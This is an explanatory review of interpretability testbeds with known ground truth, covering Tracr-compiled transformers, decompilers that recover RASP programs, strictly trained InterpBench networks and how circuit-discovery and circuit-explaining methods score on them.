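Tracr stores variables in two ways. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest (a one-hot encoding). A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number itself. The programmer can specify which to use, so the encoding is also part of the plan.

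For the program above, Lindner and colleagues obtained a network with a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions describe the input, including one for each possible token, one for each position, and a dimension called `one` that always contains 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr places a start marker before the input. The table shows some of these dimensions at the end of the computation.

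| Dimension | Component that writes it | Start marker | x | a | c | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `tokens:x` | Embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `tokens:a` | Embedding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `tokens:c` | Embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `one` | Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | First MLP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | Second attention module | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

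Every transformer layer begins with attention, but this program begins with an elementwise operation, so the compiler leaves the first attention module empty. The first MLP reads the token dimensions and writes `is_x`.

The second attention module computes the average. It gives a score of 100 to every position that the program selects and 0 to every other position. The softmax, the formula that turns scores into attention weights, raises e to the power of each score, so the unselected positions get almost no weight and the selected ones share the rest equally. At "a", the two selected positions get a weight of ½ each. The head multiplies these weights by the values of `is_x`, 1 and 0, and writes the sum, ½, into the dimension for `frac_prevs`.

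A RASP program can select no positions, but an attention head can't, because its weights must sum to one. The start marker is there to handle this case. Tracr gives it a score of 50, so it receives all the attention when the program selects nothing and a negligible amount otherwise. The second MLP is empty again, and the output matrix reads the answer from `frac_prevs`.

### What the compiler's record adds

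The record lists every variable, its direction in the residual stream, the component that writes it and the order of the steps. It also identifies the first attention module and the second MLP as idle, so a method that assigns a role to either one is wrong. Nobody has such a record for an ordinarily trained network before analysing it.

The list also distinguishes information the network still uses from information that is merely present, which a linear probe can't do. A probe can read whether a token is "x" from the embedding, because `tokens:x` contains the same information as `is_x`. The first MLP computes `is_x`, and no later component reads `tokens:x`. Immediately after this MLP, setting `is_x` to 0 at the position of the first "x" changes the outputs from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. Setting `tokens:x` to 0 at the same point changes nothing. A probe would get a perfect score from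 either dimension, but the researcher knows before running the experiment that only `is_x` is still in use.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using compiled networks to calibrate probes and other tools. They note that Conmy and colleagues had already used Tracr to test an automatic method for finding circuits.

Even when the program is known, the mechanism can be described in more than one way. Two different programs can compile to the same weights, and it is then impossible to tell from the weights which one the programmer wrote.

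### How unlike trained networks they are

A compiled transformer is easy to read because each variable has its own directions for the whole depth of the network. Trained networks usually pack information more tightly and probably reuse dimensions. Tracr also aligns its variables with individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a researcher can sometimes read the algorithm from the activations without any interpretability method. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates would hide this structure.

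Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation (the rescaling step) and fills its layers with hand-designed matrices that are mostly zeros. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper that uses RASP programs as interpretations, adds that Tracr's way of assigning blocks to layers often produces more layers than the program needs, and that its embeddings are much larger than those of real transformers.

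Some RASP programs don't translate directly. A RASP program can select positions that meet either of two conditions, but adding the scores for the two conditions would give 200 to a position that meets both and 100 to a position that meets only one. The softmax would then give almost no weight to the position that scored 100. Tracr therefore doesn't support most such combinations, though Lindner and colleagues could rewrite every program in Weiss and colleagues' paper to avoid them. RASP also can't express the graded computation of a language model, in which components make some next words more likely and others less likely.

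The largest restriction is that someone has to write the program. Weiss and colleagues say they expect nobody to write a strong language model in RASP. Even short programs take effort. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 programs with their compiled transformers, and most of the programs have between 3 and 10 RASP functions. Thurnherr and Scheurer asked language models to write the programs and checked each result in five steps, which included testing both the program and the compiled network on 1,000 inputs. The best model at the time, GPT-4-turbo, got 57 of 101 test programs right (56 per cent) with up to five attempts each, compared with 96 per cent when it wrote the same algorithms in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest by hand.

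A trained transformer may also solve a task differently from a program someone could write for it. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often. It reached 99.9 per cent accuracy with attention patterns like those of their program, but they had trained it on those patterns as well as on the answers. Without such help, they write, transformers only occasionally find the RASP solution. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the attention of a network trained to reverse sequences only partly matched the program's. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) warns that a transformer won't necessarily learn a task easily just because a short RASP program exists for it.

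Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar", and Thurnherr and Scheurer agree that it is not enough. The two groups differ on what a failure shows. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method able to interpret trained transformers should be able to interpret the simpler compiled ones, so a failure would count against the method. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, because a method might rely on features that trained networks have and compiled ones lack. In that case, a failure may only mean that the compiled network's weights are too unusual for the method.

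### Compressing a compiled network

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream. They kept all the compiled weights fixed and trained one additional matrix, W. When a component writes to the stream, W reduces its output from the original D dimensions to a smaller number d. When a component reads the stream, the transpose of W expands it to D dimensions again. Training minimised the sum of two penalties, averaged over inputs x:

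loss(f(x), f̂(x)) + Σ (h_i(x) − ĥ_i(x))², summed over layers i.

Here f and h_i are the final output and the layer outputs of the compiled network, and f̂ and ĥ_i are those of the compressed one. The first penalty is for differences between the networks' final outputs, and the second is for differences between their layer outputs.

The network for `frac_prevs` worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. The researchers needed the compiler's labels to see what the projection had kept at 8 dimensions. `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had dimensions to themselves, although `tokens:x` and `is_x` shared part of their space, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. The projection had discarded the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the program never needs, and had stored the positions along overlapping directions. Such overlap, called superposition,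 lets a network represent more quantities than it has dimensions.

A second program, which sorts numbers without repeats, gave a less reassuring result. It first computes a variable called `target_pos`, the number of smaller tokens in the input, and then moves each token to that position. For 30, 10, 20, the target positions are 2, 0 and 1. (The printed program uses "less than or equal to", which would also count the number itself and shift every position by one, but the text describes the correct count.) To count the smaller tokens, Tracr uses an attention head that attends equally to the start marker and to the w smaller tokens. The marker therefore receives a weight of 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP recovers w from that weight. For 30, the marker's weight is 1/3, so w is 2.

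The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled network. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable `target_pos`, which the compiled network stores as a one-hot vector and the compressed network appeared to store as a number along a single dimension.

The compressed network therefore gave the right output without carrying out the compiled computation exactly, even though only the projection was trained and training penalized every departure from the original layer outputs. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's annotations no longer serve as exact ground truth. It is less clear how much of the mechanism changed. The compressed network may still compute the target position and then move the token, which would be the same algorithm with a different encoding. Cosine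 similarity can't settle this, because it drops whenever a vector changes, even if the steps stay the same. A more direct test would be to swap the target positions between two runs, using an alignment map that allows for the numerical encoding.

### Translating compiled weights back into programs

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer to reverse the process by producing each program from its weights. They adapted the transformer's design from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, and gave it each weight matrix as one input token.

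On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced the original exactly in 26 per cent of cases. Another measure gave a much higher figure: 73 per cent of the recovered programs computed the same function as the original. (When the researchers supplied the correct beginning of the program at every step, exact matches rose to 30 per cent, but functional equivalence fell to 41 per cent.)

The first figure is too strict a measure of whether the decompiler found the mechanism. In one example, the only difference between the original and recovered programs was that one took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative values with 0. Counts are never negative, and Tracr builds each MLP from the values its input can take, so both versions should compile to the same weights, and a decompiler would have no way to distinguish them.

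The second figure is too lenient, because different programs can compute the same function. In a sample of 10,000 of the generated programs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5 per cent had duplicate code. Functional equivalence is a task-level score, even though the experiment has mechanism-level ground truth. Compiling each recovered program and comparing its weights with the originals would make better use of that ground truth.

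Thurnherr and Riesen don't claim that their decompiler would work on trained networks, whose weights are dense and much less orderly than those Tracr produces. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled.

### Decompiling trained transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) took on the harder problem of recovering programs from small transformers that had learned their tasks through ordinary training. They wanted to test a conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. If that is why they generalise, their weights should encode those programs.

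The method first rewrites the whole network as a program in D-RASP, a new version of RASP that uses softmax attention instead of yes-or-no selection. Every path information can take through the network becomes a separate variable. In a one-layer network, for example, a head can receive token and position information, so its query and key can interact in four ways (token with token, token with position, and so on), and each interaction becomes one `select` line. Because the program tracks tokens and positions instead of raw activations, its matrices have readable rows and columns, such as "current token" and "next token".

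Huang and colleagues prove that this translation is exact if layer normalisation multiplies every input by the same constants. Normally the multiplier depends on the input, so they train constants to replace it and check whether the network's predictions stay the same.

The translation is useless to a reader at first, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A network with four layers of four heads becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. The second stage therefore simplifies it:

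- Each connection gets a trainable gate, which can replace the information passing through it with a constant. Training keeps the output probabilities close to the original network's while penalising every connection that stays open. The method does this in rounds, first for whole components and then for individual paths, so it never has to write out the full program.
- An MLP with several inputs is split, where possible, into separate MLPs with one input each. The method then tries to replace each of these with a simple function from a library, such as one that keeps only the largest entry.
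- It tries to replace the remaining matrices with standard patterns, such as "key equals query", and pushes those that fit no pattern towards small whole numbers.

A decompilation succeeds if the resulting program has a match accuracy of at least 90 per cent. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training.

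### Programs found and not found

The 16-million-line program for finding the most frequent character in a string shrank to three lines. The first averages the token vectors over all positions, which gives each character's share of the string. The second turns the shares into logits, and the third turns the logits into probabilities. The program from a one-layer network started at 56 lines and ended up equivalent to this one.

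Another network had learned to copy lists with no repeated tokens, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. Its program first records the preceding token at every position. To continue the copy after writing 14, it finds the position whose preceding token was 14 and outputs the token there, 23. Researchers had found this pattern, known as an induction head, in language models, and earlier theoretical work had proposed it for this task.

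The trained sorting network uses a different algorithm from Tracr's sorting program. Tracr's program finds each number's place by counting the smaller numbers. The trained network outputs one number at a time, each the smallest number larger than the last, and stops when there is none. Part of the difference comes from the output format, since the compiled network produces all positions at once. Still, a researcher who had used the compiled program as ground truth for the trained network would have rejected the correct explanation.

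Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. The table shows the results for the network that generalised best on each task. Each formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as brackets nested at most four deep, and the network has to predict which symbols can come next.

| Outcome | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
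| Handled long inputs, decompiled | 8 (most frequent character, majority of bits, three interleaved majorities, sorting, counting, copying without repeated tokens, the same in reverse, copying without repeated pairs) | 9 |
| Handled long inputs, not decompiled | 0 | 5 |
| Failed on long inputs, not decompiled | 3 (copying with repeats, parity, binary addition) | 3 |

This supports the conjecture, but the link between handling long inputs and being decompilable is weaker than the algorithmic tasks in the table suggest. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts on each of the eight successful tasks. For interleaved majorities, they decompiled two networks although none of the ten handled long inputs. For copying without repeated pairs, all ten handled long inputs but only seven could be decompiled.

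A failure to decompile also doesn't show that a network lacks a simple algorithm. The networks for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep all yielded programs. The network for a depth of three was 100 per cent accurate at every length tested, but it didn't yield a program because the step that replaces layer normalisation failed. It may well count brackets as the others do, but in a way that depends on the rescaling that layer normalisation performs.

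Some of the other failures occurred because the program had to match the network on long inputs, where a network that has only learned short ones can behave erratically. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but poor beyond 100, and required a match only up to 50. This let them decompile three of the networks but not the other three, so high accuracy on a task doesn't guarantee that this method will find a short program for it.

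### Whether the recovered program belongs to the network

Nobody planted a program in these networks, so there is no original to compare with the recovered one. A match accuracy of 90 per cent or more can't replace that comparison, because most of the decompiled networks solve their tasks almost perfectly. Any correct program for the task would match them about as well, even if it worked quite differently from the way they do.

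The better argument is that Huang and colleagues derive the program from the network's weights instead of searching for one that imitates its answers. They start with an exact rewriting of the weights and remove parts, so each remaining line corresponds to a path that exists in the network. These paths are enough to produce nearly all of the network's predictions when constants replace the rest.

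The later simplifications weaken this connection. The method retrains MLPs when it splits them, and it adjusts the remaining matrices using the original task's loss, which rewards correct answers whether or not they come from the network's own computation. Library functions replaced only 34 per cent of the `select` operations, 30 per cent of the projections to logits and 19 per cent of the MLPs in the published programs. People had to interpret the rest by inspecting matrices and sample inputs. The researchers used such examples to work out that the sorting program's MLP picks out the largest entry.

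A recovered program can also be enough to produce the answer without being what the network relies on. Suppose a network computes the answer along two separate paths and adds the results. Either path could give the right prediction alone, and the penalty on open connections favours closing one of them. The recovered program would then describe a real part of the computation but omit the other path. The requirement to preserve the output probabilities makes this less likely, because closing one path would usually change them, but it doesn't rule it out. Removing the recovered paths from the full network, or swapping the program's variables between runs, would test more directly whether the network relies on the program.

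Repeated runs provide some reassurance. For 17 of 21 networks, every sufficiently accurate pruning run kept either a superset or a subset of the published connections, and for 10 of them every run gave the published program. The ten networks trained to find the most frequent character had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all yielded the same program. This agreement would be expected if the networks run one algorithm in different heads, but a method biased towards short programs could also produce it on an easy task.

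The method can find different programs for the same task in different networks. For copying strings without repeated pairs, in one network it found a program that uses an MLP to combine neighbouring tokens, and in another it found a program that uses only attention.

Compiled networks could provide part of the missing check on decompilers. If a decompiler recovers planted programs, we have more reason to trust its answers for networks without one. But Tracr's sparse weights and separate directions would make this test much easier than the real problem. A stronger test needs trained networks whose programs are known. InterpBench, a later benchmark, aims to provide them by training networks to follow given programs.

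## Networks trained to follow a known program

Training can make a network follow a known program if it penalises wrong responses to interventions as well as wrong answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls this interchange intervention training. The experimenter fixes an algorithm and an alignment map, then uses gradient descent to find weights that fit both. Distributed alignment search instead keeps the network fixed and searches for an alignment. Because interchange intervention training uses gradient descent, its weights look much more like those of an ordinary network than compiled weights do.

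### Training on swapped activations

Geiger and colleagues used interchange intervention training to improve models rather than to build testbeds. One of their tasks uses a grid of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The algorithm the network is meant to follow reads all four digits, then uses the top-left one to select the answer. Ordinary training optimizes only the final answer, whereas interchange intervention training also trains the network to store each digit in a location the experimenter chose.

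One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a base input b and a source input s, and choose a variable V of the algorithm.
2. Run the algorithm on s and record the value of V. Then run it on b with V set to that value. The result is the target output.
3. Perform the matching interchange intervention on the network, swapping the component aligned with V.
4. Penalise the difference between the network's output and the target, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

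Writing H for the algorithm, N for the network and Π(V) for the aligned component, the total penalty is

Σ Loss( H[V ← its value on s](b), N[Π(V) ← its value on s](b) ), summed over pairs b and s.

Weights that act before the swapped component can receive two corrections in one step, one through the base run and one through the source run.

A small network that computes the "and" of two bits, x and y, shows what the extra penalty can do. Its hidden units are h1 = 0.45x + 0.05y and h2 = 0.05x + 0.5y, and it outputs true if h1 + h2 − 1 is above 0. This is correct for all four inputs. The algorithm copies x into a variable aligned with h1 and y into a variable aligned with h2, then takes the "and" of the two variables.

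Replacing h1 in the run on (0, 1) with h1 from the run on (1, 0) gives the network h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.5, so its output is −0.05, or false. The same swap in the algorithm makes both variables true, so the algorithm outputs true. No ordinary input produces these values of h1 and h2 together, so training on answers alone can't directly correct the network's response to them. The network matches the algorithm on 26 of the 32 possible swaps (16 pairs of inputs for each variable), or 81.25 per cent.

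A single update on such a swap fixes the network. It raises the weight of 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight of 0.5 to about 0.55, changes the constant from −1 to about −0.95, and slightly increases the output weights. The same swap now gives about 0.13, which counts as true. All 32 swaps now give the correct answer, and the answers on the four ordinary inputs stay the same.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the penalty is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. The algorithm can also be a causal abstraction when the penalty is positive, as in the example after the update, where the outputs are on the right side of the threshold but don't match the targets exactly.

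### Components outside the circuit

The proof covers only swaps of components that the alignment map mentions. A transformer usually has other components, which the penalty never tests. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain this problem in *INTERPBENCH* using the function 3x + 2. A simple case is a network with three units, a = 3x + 2, u = x and v = −x, whose output is a + u + v. If the algorithm's only variable is aligned with a, every swap of a gives the predicted output because u and v cancel, so the training penalty is zero. But replacing u in the run on x = 1 with its value from the run on x = 5 changes the output from 5 to 9, although u should have no effect.

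Geiger and colleagues said that zero penalty establishes "constructive abstraction", a relation that Beckers and Halpern defined in 2019. Rohan Gupta, first author of *InterpBench*, disputes part of this claim on his web page about the paper. He points out that Beckers and Halpern's definition also covers interventions on parts of the network outside the alignment. The proof establishes only the weaker statement that the network and the algorithm agree on swaps of aligned components.

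Gupta and colleagues' remedy, strict interchange intervention training, adds a second kind of swap. It picks a component u that has no role in the algorithm, replaces its activations with those from a source run, and requires the network still to give the correct answer y for the base input:

Σ Loss( y, N[u ← its value on s](b) ), summed over pairs b and s.

The third and last penalty in the training objective is for wrong answers without any intervention. Gupta reports that the team also tried freezing the weights outside the circuit and blocking gradients there, but neither worked as well. He suggests that the untouched components kept adding noise to the small networks, whereas the strict penalty made some of those components' outputs much smaller.

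In tests, networks trained with the original method often had components outside the intended circuit that changed many answers when swapped. In strictly trained networks for the same tasks, swapping components outside the circuit had close to zero effect.

Testing one unused component at a time leaves another loophole, which Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. Suppose two heads that should be unused both duplicate the work of the head in the circuit. A later MLP could compare the three results and discard any one that differs from the other two. Swapping either duplicate alone would then change nothing, even though the network uses both. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore include each unused component in the swap with 50 per cent probability, so training often intervenes on several at once. They present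 the loophole as a possibility and don't report finding a network that works this way.

### InterpBench

InterpBench is a public collection of networks trained with the strict method. The current version has 86 networks, of which 85 follow RASP programs and one follows a circuit that researchers had proposed for a language model. GPT-4 helped write 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. Gupta and colleagues compiled each program with Tracr, then trained a new network to follow the compiled one.

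The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads have no role in the program. Within each layer, the training procedure assigns each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the new network, and the compiled MLP to the new network's MLP. The answer key therefore lists which whole heads and MLPs carry out the program and which variable each of them computes.

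The paper's experiments use 16 of the program-based networks and the one with the language-model circuit. The researchers trained the 16 until both kinds of swap gave the right result for every validation example. They then measured how often swapping a single component changed the answer on test inputs. Swapping a component outside the circuit never or almost never did so, except in the network for `frac_prevs`, the program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In that network, swapping one outside component changed 9 per cent of the answers.

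Gupta and colleagues repeated the check with two other interventions: replacing a component's activations with their average over the data, and setting them to zero. They also removed all the outside components at once. The table gives the results for five of the networks. For tasks with numerical answers, such as the first two, a change counts if it is at least 0.05.

| Task | Largest effect of one outside component: swap | Same: average | Same: zero | Accuracy with all outside components set to their averages |
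| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction of tokens that are "x" | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing tokens | 0% | 0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Copying the input | 1% | 1% | 0% | 63.2% |
| Detecting spam keywords | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Classifying emojis by sentiment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The results of swapping or averaging single components support the claim that the networks kept their circuits. The results in the last column, where all the outside components were replaced with their averages, support it less well. Accuracy fell below 90 per cent in nine of the 16 networks, including the one that only copies its input. Gupta and colleagues reply that changing many components at once can push activations far outside their normal range, as it also does in ordinary networks, and that numerical tasks are especially sensitive. The network for `frac_prevs` gets 84.1 per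 cent right with a tolerance of 0.25, but that is a large error for a task whose correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1.

If each outside component always had the same output at a given position, replacing any number of them with their averages at each position would change nothing. The drop in accuracy suggests that some of them vary with the input, unless the averages mixed different positions. These components might jointly contribute to the task, as in Anders and Garriga-Alonso's loophole, or add small errors that matter only in combination. The 69 networks added since the evaluation were trained with swaps of several unused components at once, which should reduce both problems.

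The trained networks resemble ordinary ones more than compiled ones do. For `frac_prevs`, the researchers compared each network's weight distribution with that of an ordinary network, trained only on the task, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. The compiled network scored 6.87 and the strictly trained one 0.16. The researchers also used one circuit-discovery method to choose which components to remove at various thresholds, then correlated the resulting accuracies with those of ordinary networks. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation was 0.80 for strictly trained networks and 0.57 for compiled ones.

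### Finding the planted circuit

InterpBench scores circuit-discovery methods with AUROC, the area under a curve that shows how a method's results change as it becomes less selective. The curve plots the share of the circuit's connections that the method finds against the share of connections outside the circuit that it wrongly includes. For a method that ranks all the connections, AUROC equals the chance that it ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

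The paper opens with a picture of three networks for one task. A circuit-discovery method scores 1 on the compiled network and 0.73 on the strictly trained network, which has the same intended circuit. The ordinary network has question marks instead of a score because nobody knows its true circuit. A researcher who tested only on compiled networks would have concluded that the method ranks connections perfectly. However, the method's errors may not explain the whole drop to 0.73. If components outside the intended circuit affect the trained network's answers, some of the connections counted as false may be real.

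Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 networks:

- ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output. It tests connections by intervening on them and removes those with an effect below a threshold.
- Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep by gradient descent, with a penalty that favours keeping few. A second version does the same for connections.
- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once. A second version improves the estimates with integrated gradients, which combine gradients from several points (ten in these tests).

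ACDC performed best overall. The table compares it with each of the other methods. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
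| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

An earlier comparison by Conmy and colleagues, using circuits identified by hand, found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. On InterpBench, ACDC is clearly better than the version of subnetwork probing for components. Its lead over the version for connections is statistically significant but tiny, with an effect size below the InterpBench paper's threshold for "small". The paper also concludes that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC because the test found no significant difference, but sixteen networks are too few to establish that.

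The training method may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in the strictly trained networks, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right result. Subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching depend on gradients, so the small gradients may partly explain their poor results. Their disadvantage could be smaller on ordinary networks.

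Hand-identified circuits can omit components that affect a model's answer. In the indirect object identification task, a language model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Researchers often use a published circuit for this task in GPT-2 small as an answer key. When Gupta and colleagues swapped components of that model, some outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the first layer's MLP changed the answer in 99.9 per cent of cases, but the original analysis had not studied this MLP, and the answer key places it outside the circuit.

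### Inside a component and beyond the tested inputs

Strict training constrains what whole heads and MLPs output but not how they compute it. Suppose a program has one variable, the exclusive-or of two bits, and the experimenter aligns it with an entire MLP. That MLP could be either of the two exclusive-or networks described earlier. One counts active inputs and the other compares them, but both would pass every test, because swapping all the hidden units at once transfers the source input's answer in either network.

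Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their training also leaves open how an attention head uses a variable. The head can use it to decide where to attend, attend in a fixed way and use the variable in what it copies, or do a mixture of both. Several of the methods they tested distinguish a head's queries, keys and values, so the researchers merged these into whole heads before scoring. As a result, being wrong about what happens inside a head would not lower a method's score.

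Many of the newer programs consist of little more than one step inside one component, such as squaring each number in a list, taking its cosine, or checking whether it is prime. For such a program, the mechanism-level ground truth specifies which MLP computes the function, but it contains almost no information about how the network squares a number or recognises a prime beyond what is in the task-level ground truth.

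The key can also include a component with no measurable role. In the network that copies its input, the key lists at least one component because the compiled program used it, but swapping that component never changed the network's answer. A discovery method that looks for changes under swaps would omit the component and score lower, even though the omission is correct for the trained network.

Training and validation both use random samples of the same kind, so the network can behave differently on other inputs without any penalty. Gupta and colleagues note that the strict penalty pushes unused components to be constant on the task's inputs but "not necessarily" elsewhere. The network can also behave differently under untested interventions. For example, setting activations to zero revealed effects that swapping them had not.

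Gupta and colleagues answer that many researchers already consider setting activations to zero unreliable. They add that replacing single components with averages, which training also didn't include, confirmed the intended circuits. Most components outside the circuits that had a large effect when set to zero also had small outputs that hardly varied. The network may depend on such a component for a constant, even though the component carries out no part of the program. They concede that a few components don't fit this explanation and that the circuits may not be "entirely true". As an improvement, they propose training parts of a component's activations to hold particular variables, which would further constrain the computation inside heads and MLPs.

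They also argue, much as Thurnherr and Scheurer do for compiled networks, that if a method fails on these tiny networks, it won't give faithful results on a large language model. Lindner and colleagues' caution about compiled networks applies here too, since a method could fail because the gradients are unusually small.

Gupta has since become much more pessimistic. He writes that the approach doesn't scale, that even the compiled programs took the team far too long, and that the work was "completely useless" despite its elegance. One obstacle is that the number of possible joint interventions doubles with every additional component, so a network with 20 unused components has more than a million combinations to swap. Sampling combinations at random makes training possible but leaves nearly all of them untested for any given pair of inputs. His verdict concerns large models with many overlapping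 tasks, and researchers can still use small networks trained this way to answer narrower questions.

### One task, six programs

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva tested whether a method can detect a difference in mechanism when the task stays the same. Their networks receive a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, and output whether it is a permutation, meaning that every number appears exactly once. For a list of three numbers, (3, 1, 2) is a permutation and (1, 2, 2) is not.

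Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs for the task. Four sort the list in ascending or descending order and check whether the result is 1 to 10 or 10 to 1. The other two count, using the fact that ten numbers drawn from ten possibilities must include every number unless one repeats. They turned each program into a transformer and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to produce 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so it is hard to tell from their answers which program each one follows.

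Their score, which they call congruity, compares two networks without requiring a description of either algorithm. It depends on a measure of how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's, and vice versa. For networks A and B, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Produce a variant of A and a variant of B, each with the same mechanism as its original.
2. Add one point if A's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of B. Add another if the same is true of B, its variant and A.
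3. Repeat this for n rounds and call the total number of points S.

congruity = 1 − |S/n − 1|

If A and B have different mechanisms, each should always be closer to its own variant, which gives two points per round and a congruity of 0. If they share a mechanism, B should be no further from A than A's own variant is, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way. The average is then one point per round, which gives a congruity of 1.

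Networks that followed the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 across the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Assuming that networks were usually closer to their own variants, they were closer in about 78.5 per cent of comparisons across the sorting programs and about 99.5 per cent of comparisons between sorting and counting. The activations therefore separated sorting from counting almost perfectly, and by this score two ways of sorting were more alike than sorting and counting were.

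The average of 0.43 probably overstates how similar the different sorting programs are. Sun and Toneva describe it as the average of the whole four-by-four block, which includes each program's comparison with itself. If those four self-comparisons scored close to 1, the average between different programs would be about 0.24.

This is a stronger test than comparing networks that happen to have learned different solutions, because the experimenters chose the mechanisms. But the low scores could reflect different algorithms or just different implementations. Each group of 100 networks comes from one hard-coded transformer, so its members may share the layout of the computation and the encoding of its variables as well as the algorithm. When Lindner and colleagues compressed their sorting network, it apparently changed a position from a one-hot vector to a single number. A linear transformation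 can turn the vector into the number but not the reverse, so two networks that carry out the same steps might still have low congruity. Comparing several differently encoded versions of one program would show how much encoding affects the scores.

Sun and Toneva also applied the score to pre-trained language models, which have no planted mechanism. For indirect object identification, earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These results agree with the earlier findings but aren't independent of them, because Sun and Toneva produced variants of a model by altering components that the earlier studies had placed outside the circuit. An error in a published circuit could therefore affect the score.

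In a third experiment, they compared two tasks in GPT-2: predicting the next token of ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was noticeably higher for closing brackets and quotation marks and for sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mainly on grammar, but no different from average for articles and prepositions. This comparison has no answer key, so it illustrates how researchers might use the score but doesn't test whether the score is right.

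### Explaining components as well as finding them

Finding a circuit leaves open what its components do. In *frac_prevs*, a discovery method might correctly select one MLP and one attention head without revealing that the MLP marks each "x" and the head averages the marks. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark for this second step. It uses 84 InterpBench networks and gives an agent the correct circuit at the start. (They say they left out two networks for indirect object identification, although Gupta and colleagues list only one.)

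The researchers traced each of the 163 circuit components to the variable it computes in the RASP program. They gave each component one of five labels (indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner) and a short description of its role. An agent has to supply a label and description for every component and describe the task as a whole. It sees examples of the network's inputs and outputs but not the program.

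Their agent, HyVE, examines one component at a time. It writes code to inspect the component's activations, proposes a role, and then designs an intervention to test that proposal. If the result contradicts the proposal, it proposes another role. It sees the list of five labels only after it has finished every component. The researchers ran it with four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the descriptions, and the lower of their scores counted.

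| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct label for the component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the component's description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

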